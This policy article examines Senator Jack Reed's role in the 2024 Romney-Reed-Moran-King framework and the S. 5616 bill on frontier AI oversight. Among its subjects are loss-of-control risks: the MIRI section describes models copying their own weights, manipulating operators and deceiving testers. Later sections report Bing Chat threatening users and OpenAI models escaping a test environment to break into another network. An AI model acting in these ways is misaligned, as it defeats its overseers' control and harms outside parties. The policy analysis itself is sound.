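# Senator Jack Reed on frontier AI risk and the Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework

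## Who Jack Reed is, and why four senators wrote about extreme AI risks

Jack Reed is a Democratic senator from Rhode Island and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In April 2024 he joined two Republicans, Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, and an independent, Angus King of Maine, in proposing federal oversight of the most advanced AI models. They wanted to keep such models from helping anyone make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They set out this framework in two pages attached to a letter to Senate colleagues. A bill based on it followed in December 2024. Reed has since worked mainly on military AI, including a 2026 bill with Senator Chris Coons of Delaware.

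### Reed's position in the Senate

Reed graduated from West Point, served as an infantry officer in the 82nd Airborne Division and later earned a law degree at Harvard. He entered the House of Representatives in 1991 and the Senate in 1997. He chaired the Armed Services Committee from February 2021 to January 2025, including when he signed the 2024 letter, and became ranking member when Republicans took over the Senate. He was the first Rhode Islander to lead the committee, according to his office's *Reed’s Committee Leadership Assignments for 117th Congress Enhance RI’s Clout*.

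The committee oversees the Defense Department, the armed forces and the national security side of nuclear energy. It also writes the annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which authorized $883.7 billion for fiscal year 2025. Reed's office lists his other seats in *Reed Announces Committee Leadership Assignments for 119th Congress*. He sits on the Appropriations subcommittees that fund defense and the Commerce Department, where the December 2024 bill would have placed its AI safety office. He is the most senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, though Senate rules stop him from leading two full committees at once. His Armed Services post also lets him attend the Intelligence Committee's closed-door briefings, though he has no vote there.

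Rhode Island voters re-elected Reed to a sixth term on November 3, 2026, by about 67 percent to 29 over the Republican Raymond McKay, and Democrats won the Senate majority the same day. *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that he will lead the Armed Services Committee in the new Congress, which begins in January 2027. Reed told the reporter Christopher Shea that he expects the chairmanship but is waiting for the formal vote (*Rhode Island’s congressional delegation prepares for more influence in Washington*, 2026). Shea reports plans for the committee to review military operations in Iran and the Caribbean first and then officials' financial ties to private industry, but none concerning AI.

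### Frontier models, compute and two kinds of harm

A frontier model is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and summarize a contract. A law needs a more precise definition to make clear which companies it covers. In 2023 and 2024, American policymakers based their definitions on training compute, the total number of calculations a developer's computers perform while training a model.

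Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its outputs fit the training data better. Each adjustment takes arithmetic operations, which can be counted. A compute threshold is a legal line set at some total number of operations, in this case 10^26, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros. This is convenient because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. But compute is only a rough guide to ability. Two models trained with the same total may differ greatly in how well they can answer questions about pathogens, and better training methods get more ability out of each operation.

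Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as a terrorist who asks a chatbot how to culture a dangerous bacterium. Loss of control occurs when an AI system causes harm by acting in ways its developers and users did not intend and cannot stop. The distinction matters for policy because the usual defenses against misuse (training a model to refuse certain requests, vetting customers, guarding the model against theft) are designed to stop outsiders and do much less if the system itself is the problem.

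### Executive Order 14110

The 10^26 figure came from *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order defined a class of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. The first two are cases of misuse. The third is a loss-of-control risk, and the senators left it off their own list six months later.

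Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing these models or intended to. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the internal numbers that training produces), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government issued guidance for such tests, companies had to report any tests they had done on subjects including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to replicate itself. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

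The numerical thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall short of the maximum and would take longer.

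All of these were duties to report to the government. Nothing in the reporting section let an official stop a company from releasing a model it had reported on. The duties also came from an executive order, which a later president could revoke, and President Donald Trump did so in January 2025. AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies now marks the order as defunct in the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

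### The argument of the April 2024 letter

The order was still in force on April 16, 2024, when Romney, Reed, Moran and King wrote to the four senators who led the chamber's AI working group: Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. In their three-page letter, which has 28 notes (U.S. Senate, 2024), they cited warnings from officials and researchers that advanced AI could help people make weapons capable of mass harm. They argued that much of the necessary knowledge was already public, but an AI model could gather it in one place and give it to people without training. Because the government might lack the legal authority to respond, they said Congress should consider a permanent framework, and they outlined safeguards and licences for the largest models.

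Two of the signatories had a professional interest in the subject. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee, and King chaired its subcommittee on Strategic Forces, which deals with nuclear weapons. King had also co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which worked on national cyber strategy, according to his Senate office's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). The letter reads like a defense document. The senators acknowledge concerns about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs in the opening paragraph, then leave them to other proposals.

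The senators cite warnings from the Defense Department, a State Department advisory board, the intelligence agencies and several officials who had testified to Congress. These warnings show that officials were worried about the future, but most are worded conditionally. The clearest example comes from Rick Stevens, an associate director of the Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory. He told senators in September 2023 that a small group working in secret could develop a novel chemical, biological or cyber threat, given "sufficiently powerful AI tools". As the senators quote it, his forecast gives no date or level of AI capability at which this would become possible.

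The research they cite comes closer to evidence about actual models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon found that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can assist in biological and chemical research, and said this raised "substantial concerns" about safety and illicit use. The senators also cite, as a group, work from the RAND Corporation, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and people affiliated with MIT, Harvard and two biosecurity organizations, SecureBio and SecureDNA. They say this work shows that certain models could produce outputs that could help someone develop a bioweapon or carry out a biological attack.

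That is a modest finding, since it is hedged with "could" twice and a textbook could also assist. Measuring how much danger a model adds would require comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only a search engine and a library, to see which group gets further. The senators report no such comparison, and no figure for how much further anyone got. Their summary supports the claim that a risk was worth investigating in 2024, but does much less to show how large the risk was.

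The senators concede in their letter that a dedicated person, particularly one with expertise, can already find much of the information on the internet. But they argue that the risk becomes clearer when one imagines all of it "aggregated in one tool" that a person with no expertise could question in plain language. This is the most important step in the letter because it places the danger in making public knowledge easier to find, sort and understand, rather than in revealing secret knowledge.

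The senators' best illustration is an article by Matt Korda for the online publication Outrider, which they call an "alarming study". Korda got a language model to produce instructions for a dirty bomb, a device that spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The model first gave only widely available information, then more precise estimates and recommendations as Korda asked further questions. This is the kind of patient tutoring the senators feared. But the experiment tested whether the model would answer, and nobody tried to build anything from the answers. A dirty bomb is a radiological weapon, a category that the April framework omits and the December bill adds. The letter describes no comparable experiment with a nuclear weapon, so the nuclear part of the senators' case has the least support.

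Biden's order spoke of designing, synthesizing, acquiring and using a weapon, and someone who gets design advice from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A model can coach a person through laboratory work, which is a real worry, but the senators' evidence mostly concerns information. Their letter is stronger on cyber attacks, because there the instructions are very nearly the weapon. The senators cite a Homeland Security assessment that AI could make attacks larger, faster and harder to detect, and a warning by the FBI director, Christopher Wray, that attackers would not need long to exploit AI. They grant that the same models may help defenders.

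The senators rely on Jeff Alstott's testimony at a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 19, 2023, for their claim that the government might be unable to respond. Biden signed his order about six weeks later, so by the time of the letter in April 2024 the government had some authority, at least to demand information. The senators describe the order's reporting rules in detail and ask for something permanent. The order was revoked nine months after the letter, which made it much harder to argue, as a skeptic could have in April 2024, that Congress should wait and see how the order worked.

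### What had changed by 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. It directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to coordinate in assessing how advanced models might be used in offensive and defensive cyber operations. The order reflects the government's concerns and does not measure any model's abilities. But the administration had thrown out Biden's rules and had little political reason to exaggerate the danger, so its decision to have agencies assess the offensive uses of frontier models makes the senators' cyber warning look well judged. The same reasoning does not apply to biological weapons,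 because an attacker has to handle living material as well as information.

The new order goes only part of the way toward the authority the senators wanted. Under it, developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Federal Register text also rules out reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. One could argue that some older statute already allows more, but this order gives the government no obvious recourse if a developer declines, which is close to the gap the four senators described in 2024.

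### Reed's statement and Romney's

Each of the four senators issued his own statement, and Reed's best shows what he wanted to stress. "We can't wait to act," he said in his office's release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. He added that oversight must keep pace with technology while supporting innovation. He also spoke of AI's "security threats and ethical issues", though the framework doesn't address ethics beyond preventing the four kinds of weapons.

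Romney saw enormous risks to national security and to "our humanity at large" from foreign adversaries and bad actors who would misuse advanced AI. Yet he offered the proposal as a starting point for discussion, to be pursued without hampering American innovation. Reed mentioned neither adversaries nor humanity's future, but he was more impatient. This contrast may not mean much, since each man contributed only a few sentences to a joint press release. Neither mentioned AI systems escaping human control. Reed's phrase "catastrophic challenges" could include it, but the framework he was endorsing deals with weapons and the people who might build them.

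## The April 2024 framework: licences for the most advanced models

The framework was a proposal that Congress never enacted. In their letter, the four senators said they were trying "to start a dialogue" and asked experts and industry for comments that would help them turn it into law. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) gives April 16, 2024 as the date of proposal and, wrongly, of enactment. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes the December 2024 bill as "crafted based on" the framework, and that bill would have had little purpose if the framework were already law.

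### Which models it covered

The framework's duties would apply only to models that met two conditions. First, training the model used more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the senators took from Executive Order 14110. Second, the model was either broadly capable and general-purpose, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators meant the framework to cover only future models, and they wanted officials to review the threshold regularly.

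The framework covered only models that met both conditions, so it dropped the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that Biden's order had set for biology models. A model built to design viruses and trained with 10^25 operations would have been exempt from every duty, although biological weapons come first on the senators' list. The senators don't explain the change. As written, the second condition does little except exempt very large models built for an unrelated specialty, such as weather forecasting.

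### Three stages of oversight

Oversight would have started with the hardware. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have had to report big purchases and heavy use to the overseer, and to identify and vet their customers, particularly foreign ones. The senators suggested using the order's thresholds to define "large". These reports would have given the government a second source of information, since a developer that did not disclose a training run would still have needed to get computing power from somewhere. The check would have been weaker for a company like Google, which designs its own chips and trains models in its own data centers.

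Developers would have to notify the overseer when they were developing a frontier model and again before they began training it. They would also have to build in safeguards against the four extreme risks and meet cybersecurity standards intended to prevent anyone from leaking or stealing the model. The framework states only that developers "could be required" to report their safeguards and security measures, which leaves Congress to decide whether the overseer would learn about either before the final stage.

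Before release, the developer would have to pass an evaluation and obtain a licence. Evaluators would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so they could not refuse a licence because a model was biased or likely to cost people their jobs. Licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, which lets anyone download and modify it, while a riskier model might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public use.

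Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed a federal licensing agency for advanced models in 2023, as Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* recounts. KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* compares the framework's tiers to the European Union's AI rules. The resemblance is loose because, by KSL's account, the European rules single out risky uses of AI, whereas Romney, Reed, Moran and King wanted to grade the models themselves.

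In their two-page framework, the senators do not say what makes a safeguard "sufficient", how long an evaluation may take or whether a developer can appeal. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which compares the framework with four other proposals for governing AI, points out that it also names no penalty for breaking the rules. One of the other four, California's SB 1047, was less strict in that it required no licences, but it would have let the state's attorney general sue developers that broke its rules. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

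### Four possible overseers

The senators offered Congress four candidates for the job and did not choose between them. One was a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for national security risks. The senators said such a body could draw on each department's specialists while keeping the departments coordinated. Another was the Commerce Department, which could use its National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. The senators did not explain why these agencies would suit the work.

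The senators make a fuller case for the Energy Department, which has expertise in high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories, and has long handled classified information and restricted data. Their last option is a new agency, which they justify by arguing that frontier models pose novel risks that don't fit any existing agency's job.

The Department of Energy seems best suited to handling the nuclear risk and keeping secrets. The Commerce Department had a practical advantage because companies were already reporting to it under Biden's order, and the senators chose it in their December bill. A new agency would have had the clearest mission but would probably have taken the longest to get started.

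Wherever the office was housed, the senators wanted it to combine skilled AI scientists and engineers with experts in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, whom other agencies could lend. Staffing it may have been harder than choosing a department. Narayanan and colleagues found that four of the five proposals they compared depended on the government having enough technical talent, and they warned that the country is short of it.

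### MIRI's objection: loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, submitted comments to Romney's office on May 17, 2024. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it dealt only with misuse. MIRI argued that a capable model might cause a catastrophe even when a well-meaning and well-informed person was using it.

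MIRI cited a mild real-life example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, which Microsoft had neither intended nor expected. MIRI worried about the same unpredictability in models that can act on their own. Such a model might launch a cyber attack to get more resources, copy its own weights to a less secure computer, or manipulate the people running it.

The framework put its evaluation just before release, but a model could copy itself out of the company earlier, during training or internal use. MIRI therefore wanted tests for this kind of behavior from the training stage onward, and outside audits so that companies would not be "grading their own homework". It admitted that such tests are harder than tests for misuse, which measure what a person can get out of a model. Testers would have to establish everything the model is able to do, and nobody yet knew how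 to measure that reliably.

The senators' framework would have required the overseer to study unforeseen problems and new risks and report them to Congress, which could then extend the list of four weapons risks. MIRI thought that security measures against thieves would probably help, at least at first, against a model trying to copy itself. But an evaluator who caught a model deceiving its testers would have had no clear grounds for refusing a licence, because the evaluation covered only those four risks.

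This gap looks more serious now than it did in 2024. In August 2026 Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, cited "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents" as a reason for Congress to act. Such incidents are close to what MIRI had described.

### The compute threshold

MIRI also expected that the threshold would have to fall as training methods improved. It cited research suggesting that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a threshold meant to catch the same level of ability would fall to a sixteenth of its original value, or about 6 × 10^24 operations, by December 2026.

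Others complained that a fixed threshold would cover too many companies, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross it, including those nowhere near the frontier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes this as perhaps the most common criticism of the threshold in SB 1047, which used the same 10^26 figure.

These complaints imply opposite changes to the threshold, and which change is right depends on the threshold's purpose. If the danger is a particular ability, such as coaching a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If the aim is to regulate only the leading developers, it should rise as computing gets cheaper. The senators wanted both, since they justify their rules by what models might be able to do but promise to cover "only the very largest and most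 advanced models". Regular reviews would let officials change the threshold, but the framework doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and argue that even frequent updates would not fix the threshold, because training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Their main example is o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that works through a problem before answering. It does better on many tasks when given more time to think, with no extra training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

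Compute is also becoming harder to count. Companies may generate artificial training data with other models, restart failed runs or try techniques that don't work, and a law would have to specify which of this compute to count. A company near the threshold would have good reason to prefer a rule that kept it below.

This is the most damaging criticism of the framework's definition, since a small but capable model would avoid every stage of oversight except perhaps the hardware reports. The flaw is fairly easy to fix. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) recommends covering any model that meets at least one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 operations or a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research, whatever the size of their models. They concede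 that nobody has found a technical property of models that works better than compute.

### Licences, newcomers and open models

Some critics of licensing wrote before the framework appeared, and others long after. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, drew on his experience to argue in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that licences end up protecting the companies that hold them. The commission issues more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters' licences once came with expectations of fairness and diversity, but the industry gradually got these weakened or removed.

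Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a market-oriented think tank, made a related point when the Trump administration was considering government approval of new models. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), he argued that established companies can absorb the expense of getting approval much more easily than startups can.

The senators wrote in their letter that new rules must "not bar new entrants", who would help drive innovation. A startup that trains only small models would fall below the framework's threshold and need no licence. But a startup trying to catch up with the leaders would face the same evaluation as OpenAI, with far less money to pay for it. The framework offers such a company no fee relief and sets no deadline for decisions.

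IBM objected to licensing on behalf of open-source development as well as its own business. It told the White House in 2023 that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023). Roll Call reported that Chris Padilla, an IBM vice president, later told reporters that the government should instead hold developers and users legally liable for harm. Liability is a poor fit for a biological attack, however, because courts act after the harm. Padilla also argued that a large community of outside developers would find dangers that a single company might miss.

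The framework is more open to open models than these critics might have expected, since it expressly allows a licence for open-source release. Deciding which models qualify is harder. MIRI warned that anyone who has a model's weights can quickly and cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and that evaluators should therefore judge an open model as if it had no such training. The senators' test covers whether a developer has built in sufficient safeguards, but not whether they would survive release. Evaluators who ignored that question could approve a model that became dangerous within days.

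Lyons doubted that officials could certify any model as safe, because even its developers cannot predict how it will respond to every request. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, likewise give deep uncertainty as one reason drug-style approval, "simplistically applied", suits frontier AI poorly. The senators' framework partly addresses this problem by evaluating only whether a model gives substantial help with four kinds of weapon. That is still hard to test, but it is a much narrower question than whether the model is safe.

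### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

The letter was addressed to Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, who made up the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They published their own plan for AI legislation on May 15, 2024, two days before the deadline for comments on the framework. The group endorsed several pending bills by name, but not the framework, and did not propose licences. It urged companies to test their systems and hold back any that failed industry standards. It also asked Senate committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, with proxy measures where tests were inadequate, and to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release.

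The working group accepted that AI could increase the danger from bioweapons, supported funding to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and asked committees to decide when an AI system would be dangerous enough in an adversary's hands to justify classifying it. But its roadmap left the committees to decide when to require an evaluation, which the April framework had already specified.

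Romney was unimpressed, telling Roll Call the following month that "there's been no action taken yet". He thought a law was unlikely that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses". The Center for AI Policy complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination". The Future of Life Institute feared that leaving the work to committees would delay it until it was too late, and called for licences for the most advanced systems.

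IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, but most of the civil society groups covered in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) disliked it. They complained mainly about civil rights, bias and corporate power, so their disappointment is weak evidence of how much support the Romney-Reed approach had. The AI Now Institute was an exception, as its directors wanted companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them.

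### Government approval without a licensing law

In 2026, the federal government restricted the release of some models in ways that resembled licensing. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for clearance to launch it widely.

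Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, calls this a de facto licensing system that operates in secret and without clear authority from Congress. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants public disclosure and a right to go to court. The 2024 framework would have addressed part of his complaint, since Congress would have named the overseer and limited the grounds for refusal, but it too gave developers no right to go to court.

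## The December 2024 bill: a safety review office in the Commerce Department

On December 19, 2024, Romney introduced a bill that turned the framework into legal text. Reed, Moran and King cosponsored it, as did Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department with the power to block the release of dangerous frontier models. It also specified how long a review could take, how a developer could appeal, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules, all of which the senators had left open in April.

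### From licences to a power to prohibit

The biggest change was that a developer could release a model if the government did nothing. The framework would have required a licence, so a slow or undecided official would have kept the model off the market. S. 5616 allowed the release unless the under secretary who ran the office prohibited it. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan called this a "presumption of approval" that would prevent unnecessary roadblocks. The bill doesn't use that phrase, but its review process has that effect.

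The senators gave up some flexibility in exchange. The framework's licence tiers would have let officials approve a model for vetted customers while keeping its weights off the internet. The bill defines "deploy" as giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to the model, whether by selling it, hosting it or publishing it as open source. The under secretary could only allow or prohibit deployment, so an official who objected only to open release would have had to block the model altogether or persuade the company to submit a narrower plan.

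The bill also dropped the April proposal's requirement that developers notify the government before training a model. They would have had to follow federal standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity while building a model, and report that they had done so. Chip sellers and cloud companies would mainly have had to identify their foreign customers and report suspicious ones, rather than report large purchases and heavy use as the April proposal had suggested. Owners of the largest data centers would have had to report each facility's location and owner, but the office would not necessarily have known what was being trained there.

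The senators added radiological weapons to the four extreme risks, which covered the dirty bomb from their April letter. The under secretary could not have required developers to test for any risk outside these five, so MIRI's objection about loss of control still stood. A determined under secretary might still have required some testing for loss of control, because a model that hacks its way out of its developer's network presumably poses a cyber risk, and the bill's definition of red-teaming includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" related to the five risks.

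### The office and its staff

The president would have appointed the Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, subject to Senate confirmation. The appointee needed experience in national security, though not in AI. The staff had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The list oddly omitted chemistry, even though the office's work would have covered chemical weapons. The under secretary could have added experts in other fields.

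Eight agencies, including the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The Defense Department is not itself one of the eight, although the National Security Agency is part of it. The office could have hired and paid up to 50 employees outside the usual civil service rules, a sensible response to the government's shortage of technical talent. The bill authorized $50 million.

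The bill gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to open the office and set a one-year deadline for the evaluation, the grading rubrics and the regulations. If the office had opened on the last permitted day, its staff would have had only about six months to design tests for five kinds of weapon, possibly while the Senate was still considering who should lead them.

### The take-home test and baseline risk

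The office would have designed a test, which the sponsors called a "take-home test", for developers to run on their own models. Developers would have sent in their results, and officials would have graded them with standard rubrics to decide whether the model had sufficient safeguards. The officials could have asked for more material, but they would not have had to repeat any of the tests.

This would have spared the government from running every test itself, but under S. 5616 it would have assessed a company's testing using only the results the company submitted. Those results depend heavily on how hard the testers try, and a company with a product to launch has little reason to try very hard. MIRI had asked for outside audits for this reason.

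The test had to measure whether a model increased the five risks above a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". This was an improvement on the April letter, which had reported no such comparison.

Suppose 5 out of 100 people using a search engine can write a workable plan for one step in making a pathogen, and 20 out of 100 can do so with the new model. The model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, or quadrupled it. The office would have had to decide whether to judge the absolute or the relative increase, and how large an increase was too large. It would also have had to decide whom to test, because the bill refers only to "a person" and a model might help a novice a great deal but a trained microbiologist hardly at all.

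The baseline is a person who lacks any *covered* frontier model but may use smaller ones. As these unregulated models improve, that person can do more harm, so a new frontier model looks safer by comparison. But the new model would still be compared with having no covered frontier model, even if several at least as capable were already on sale. Officials could therefore have prohibited a model that gave a terrorist nothing new.

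### One model's path through the process

Suppose the bill had become law and a company had reported the location of its data center, which ran exactly at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The company would have no duty to tell the office when it started training a general-purpose model there. Training would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days at full speed, or about 29 days if the machines averaged 40 percent of that speed.

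The company then spends a month on the evaluation and finds that the model gives novices considerable help with a dangerous pathogen. It adds safeguards, sends its results to the office with a written notice, and plans to launch. The under secretary accepts the notice on day 60 and opens a review, which must finish within 90 days, or by about day 150. The reviewers conclude that users could easily get around the safeguards. The under secretary has five more days to tell the company that it may not release the model, and must explain why.

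The company can then fix the problem and ask for another review, which the office must prioritize and finish within 90 days. If the company asks on day 180, the review must finish by about day 270. The company can also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A model that took a month to train could therefore wait seven months after the first notice. A single review could take 90 days, three times as long as the voluntary government access period in Trump's June 2026 order.

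A company that released a prohibited model would face fines of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly deployed it could go to prison for up to 10 years. The attorney general could also ask a federal court to stop the release. The bill gave the company no explicit right to sue, although general administrative law would probably have allowed it to challenge a final decision.

### Gaps in the text

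The company in that example waited for the review to end, but the bill did not expressly require it to. A developer had to run the evaluation and notify the office before release. After that, it could deploy the model unless the under secretary had already prohibited it. A company could have sent its notice on Monday and published the weights on Tuesday. A prohibition three months later would have been nearly useless, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. The review was also optional, so the office might never have looked at the results. The Commerce Secretary could have fixed much of this by regulation, because the bill allowed the secretary to set timelines for these duties. But a waiting period is important enough that it should have been in the bill itself.

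The penalties had a related weakness because a developer could have avoided the prison term by never sending a notice. The prison term applied only to prohibited models. The under secretary could prohibit a model only after a review, and a first review could begin only after the developer sent a notice. A company that never sent one would still have risked daily fines and a court order.

The bill also had no clear procedure for a model found to be dangerous after its release. Under S. 5616, the office would have had no express power to reopen a case once the 90 days had passed. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models reportedly concerned a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and testers often find such flaws only after launch.

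A developer's internal use of a model did not count as deployment either, so a company could have used a new model for months to write software or run experiments without submitting an evaluation. Models can cause harm before deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being instructed to, according to a letter from five senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The bill's security and red-teaming standards might have made such an escape less likely, but its main power, to prohibit deployment, would not have applied.

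The bill also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covered a model only if the model was "accessible to users in the United States", but before release a model usually has no users outside the company. Read literally, the bill might not have imposed its pre-release duties until after release. A court would probably have read the clause more sensibly. The clause was probably meant to reach foreign models offered to Americans, though fining a developer in Beijing would have been hard.

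### How many models the bill would cover now

In December 2024, the sponsors described the bill as limited to models "still yet to be developed". That was accurate at the time. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released about two months later in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

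The number of models above the threshold today is uncertain because developers often disclose too little for anyone to calculate their models' training compute. Epoch AI's list as of mid-2025 has only one other estimate above the threshold, a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In a later summary, Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which it calls the largest known training run. Three models therefore have public estimates above the threshold, but the actual number is surely much higher.

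In 2025, Epoch AI expected around 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 24 by the end of 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 12 to 38. Its median for the end of 2025 was 7, which implies about 17 new models during 2026. If each review took the full 90 days, the office would have had about four under way at a time. That seems manageable for a staff of specialists, but the paper's forecast rises to 81 models by the end of 2028.

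The real workload could have been much larger. Epoch AI counts models built from the same training run as one, but the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, meaning trains it a little further for a particular purpose. A university laboratory that adapted a large open model could have become a frontier developer, with reporting duties and possible fines of $1 million a day. This is hard to reconcile with the senators' wish, repeated in the bill, not to "bar new entrants".

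Only Congress could have changed the threshold, by passing another law. Every two years the Commerce Secretary would have sent it recommended changes based on what models could do.

### Supporters, and the end of the bill

In his statement on the bill, Reed added a warning that adversaries might exploit AI "to threaten American security and leadership" and dropped his April insistence that the country could not wait to act. The change fits a bill with "American Dominance" in its title, introduced a month before Trump took office. Romney again called the proposal a starting point for discussion, this time with the incoming administration as well as Congress.

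Two advocacy groups welcomed S. 5616. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, argued that Congress could not leave AI risk until the last minute as it does with government funding bills. The sponsors introduced the bill only 15 days before the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. No company or trade group seems to have opposed it by name, but this is weak evidence of consent because opponents had little reason to fight a bill with no time to pass.

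The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. AIP's bill tracker entry, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no action after the bill's introduction. The bill expired when that Congress ended, and Romney, who had not run for re-election, retired the same day. The other four sponsors, including Reed, remained in the Senate, but none appears to have reintroduced it.

### The 2026 alternatives

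The closest successor came from the House, where Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the *FRONTIER Act*, whose text is dated July 22, 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts an under secretary in the Commerce Department, but requires no government review before release. Instead, the largest developers would hire outside verifiers, licensed by the department, to assess their safety practices at least every six months. This requirement would cover companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

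Obernolte's bill fills several gaps in S. 5616. It covers models that evade human control and applies to developers' internal use of their models. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use, and the developer could challenge a final order in court. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers for safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, a subject S. 5616 did not address.

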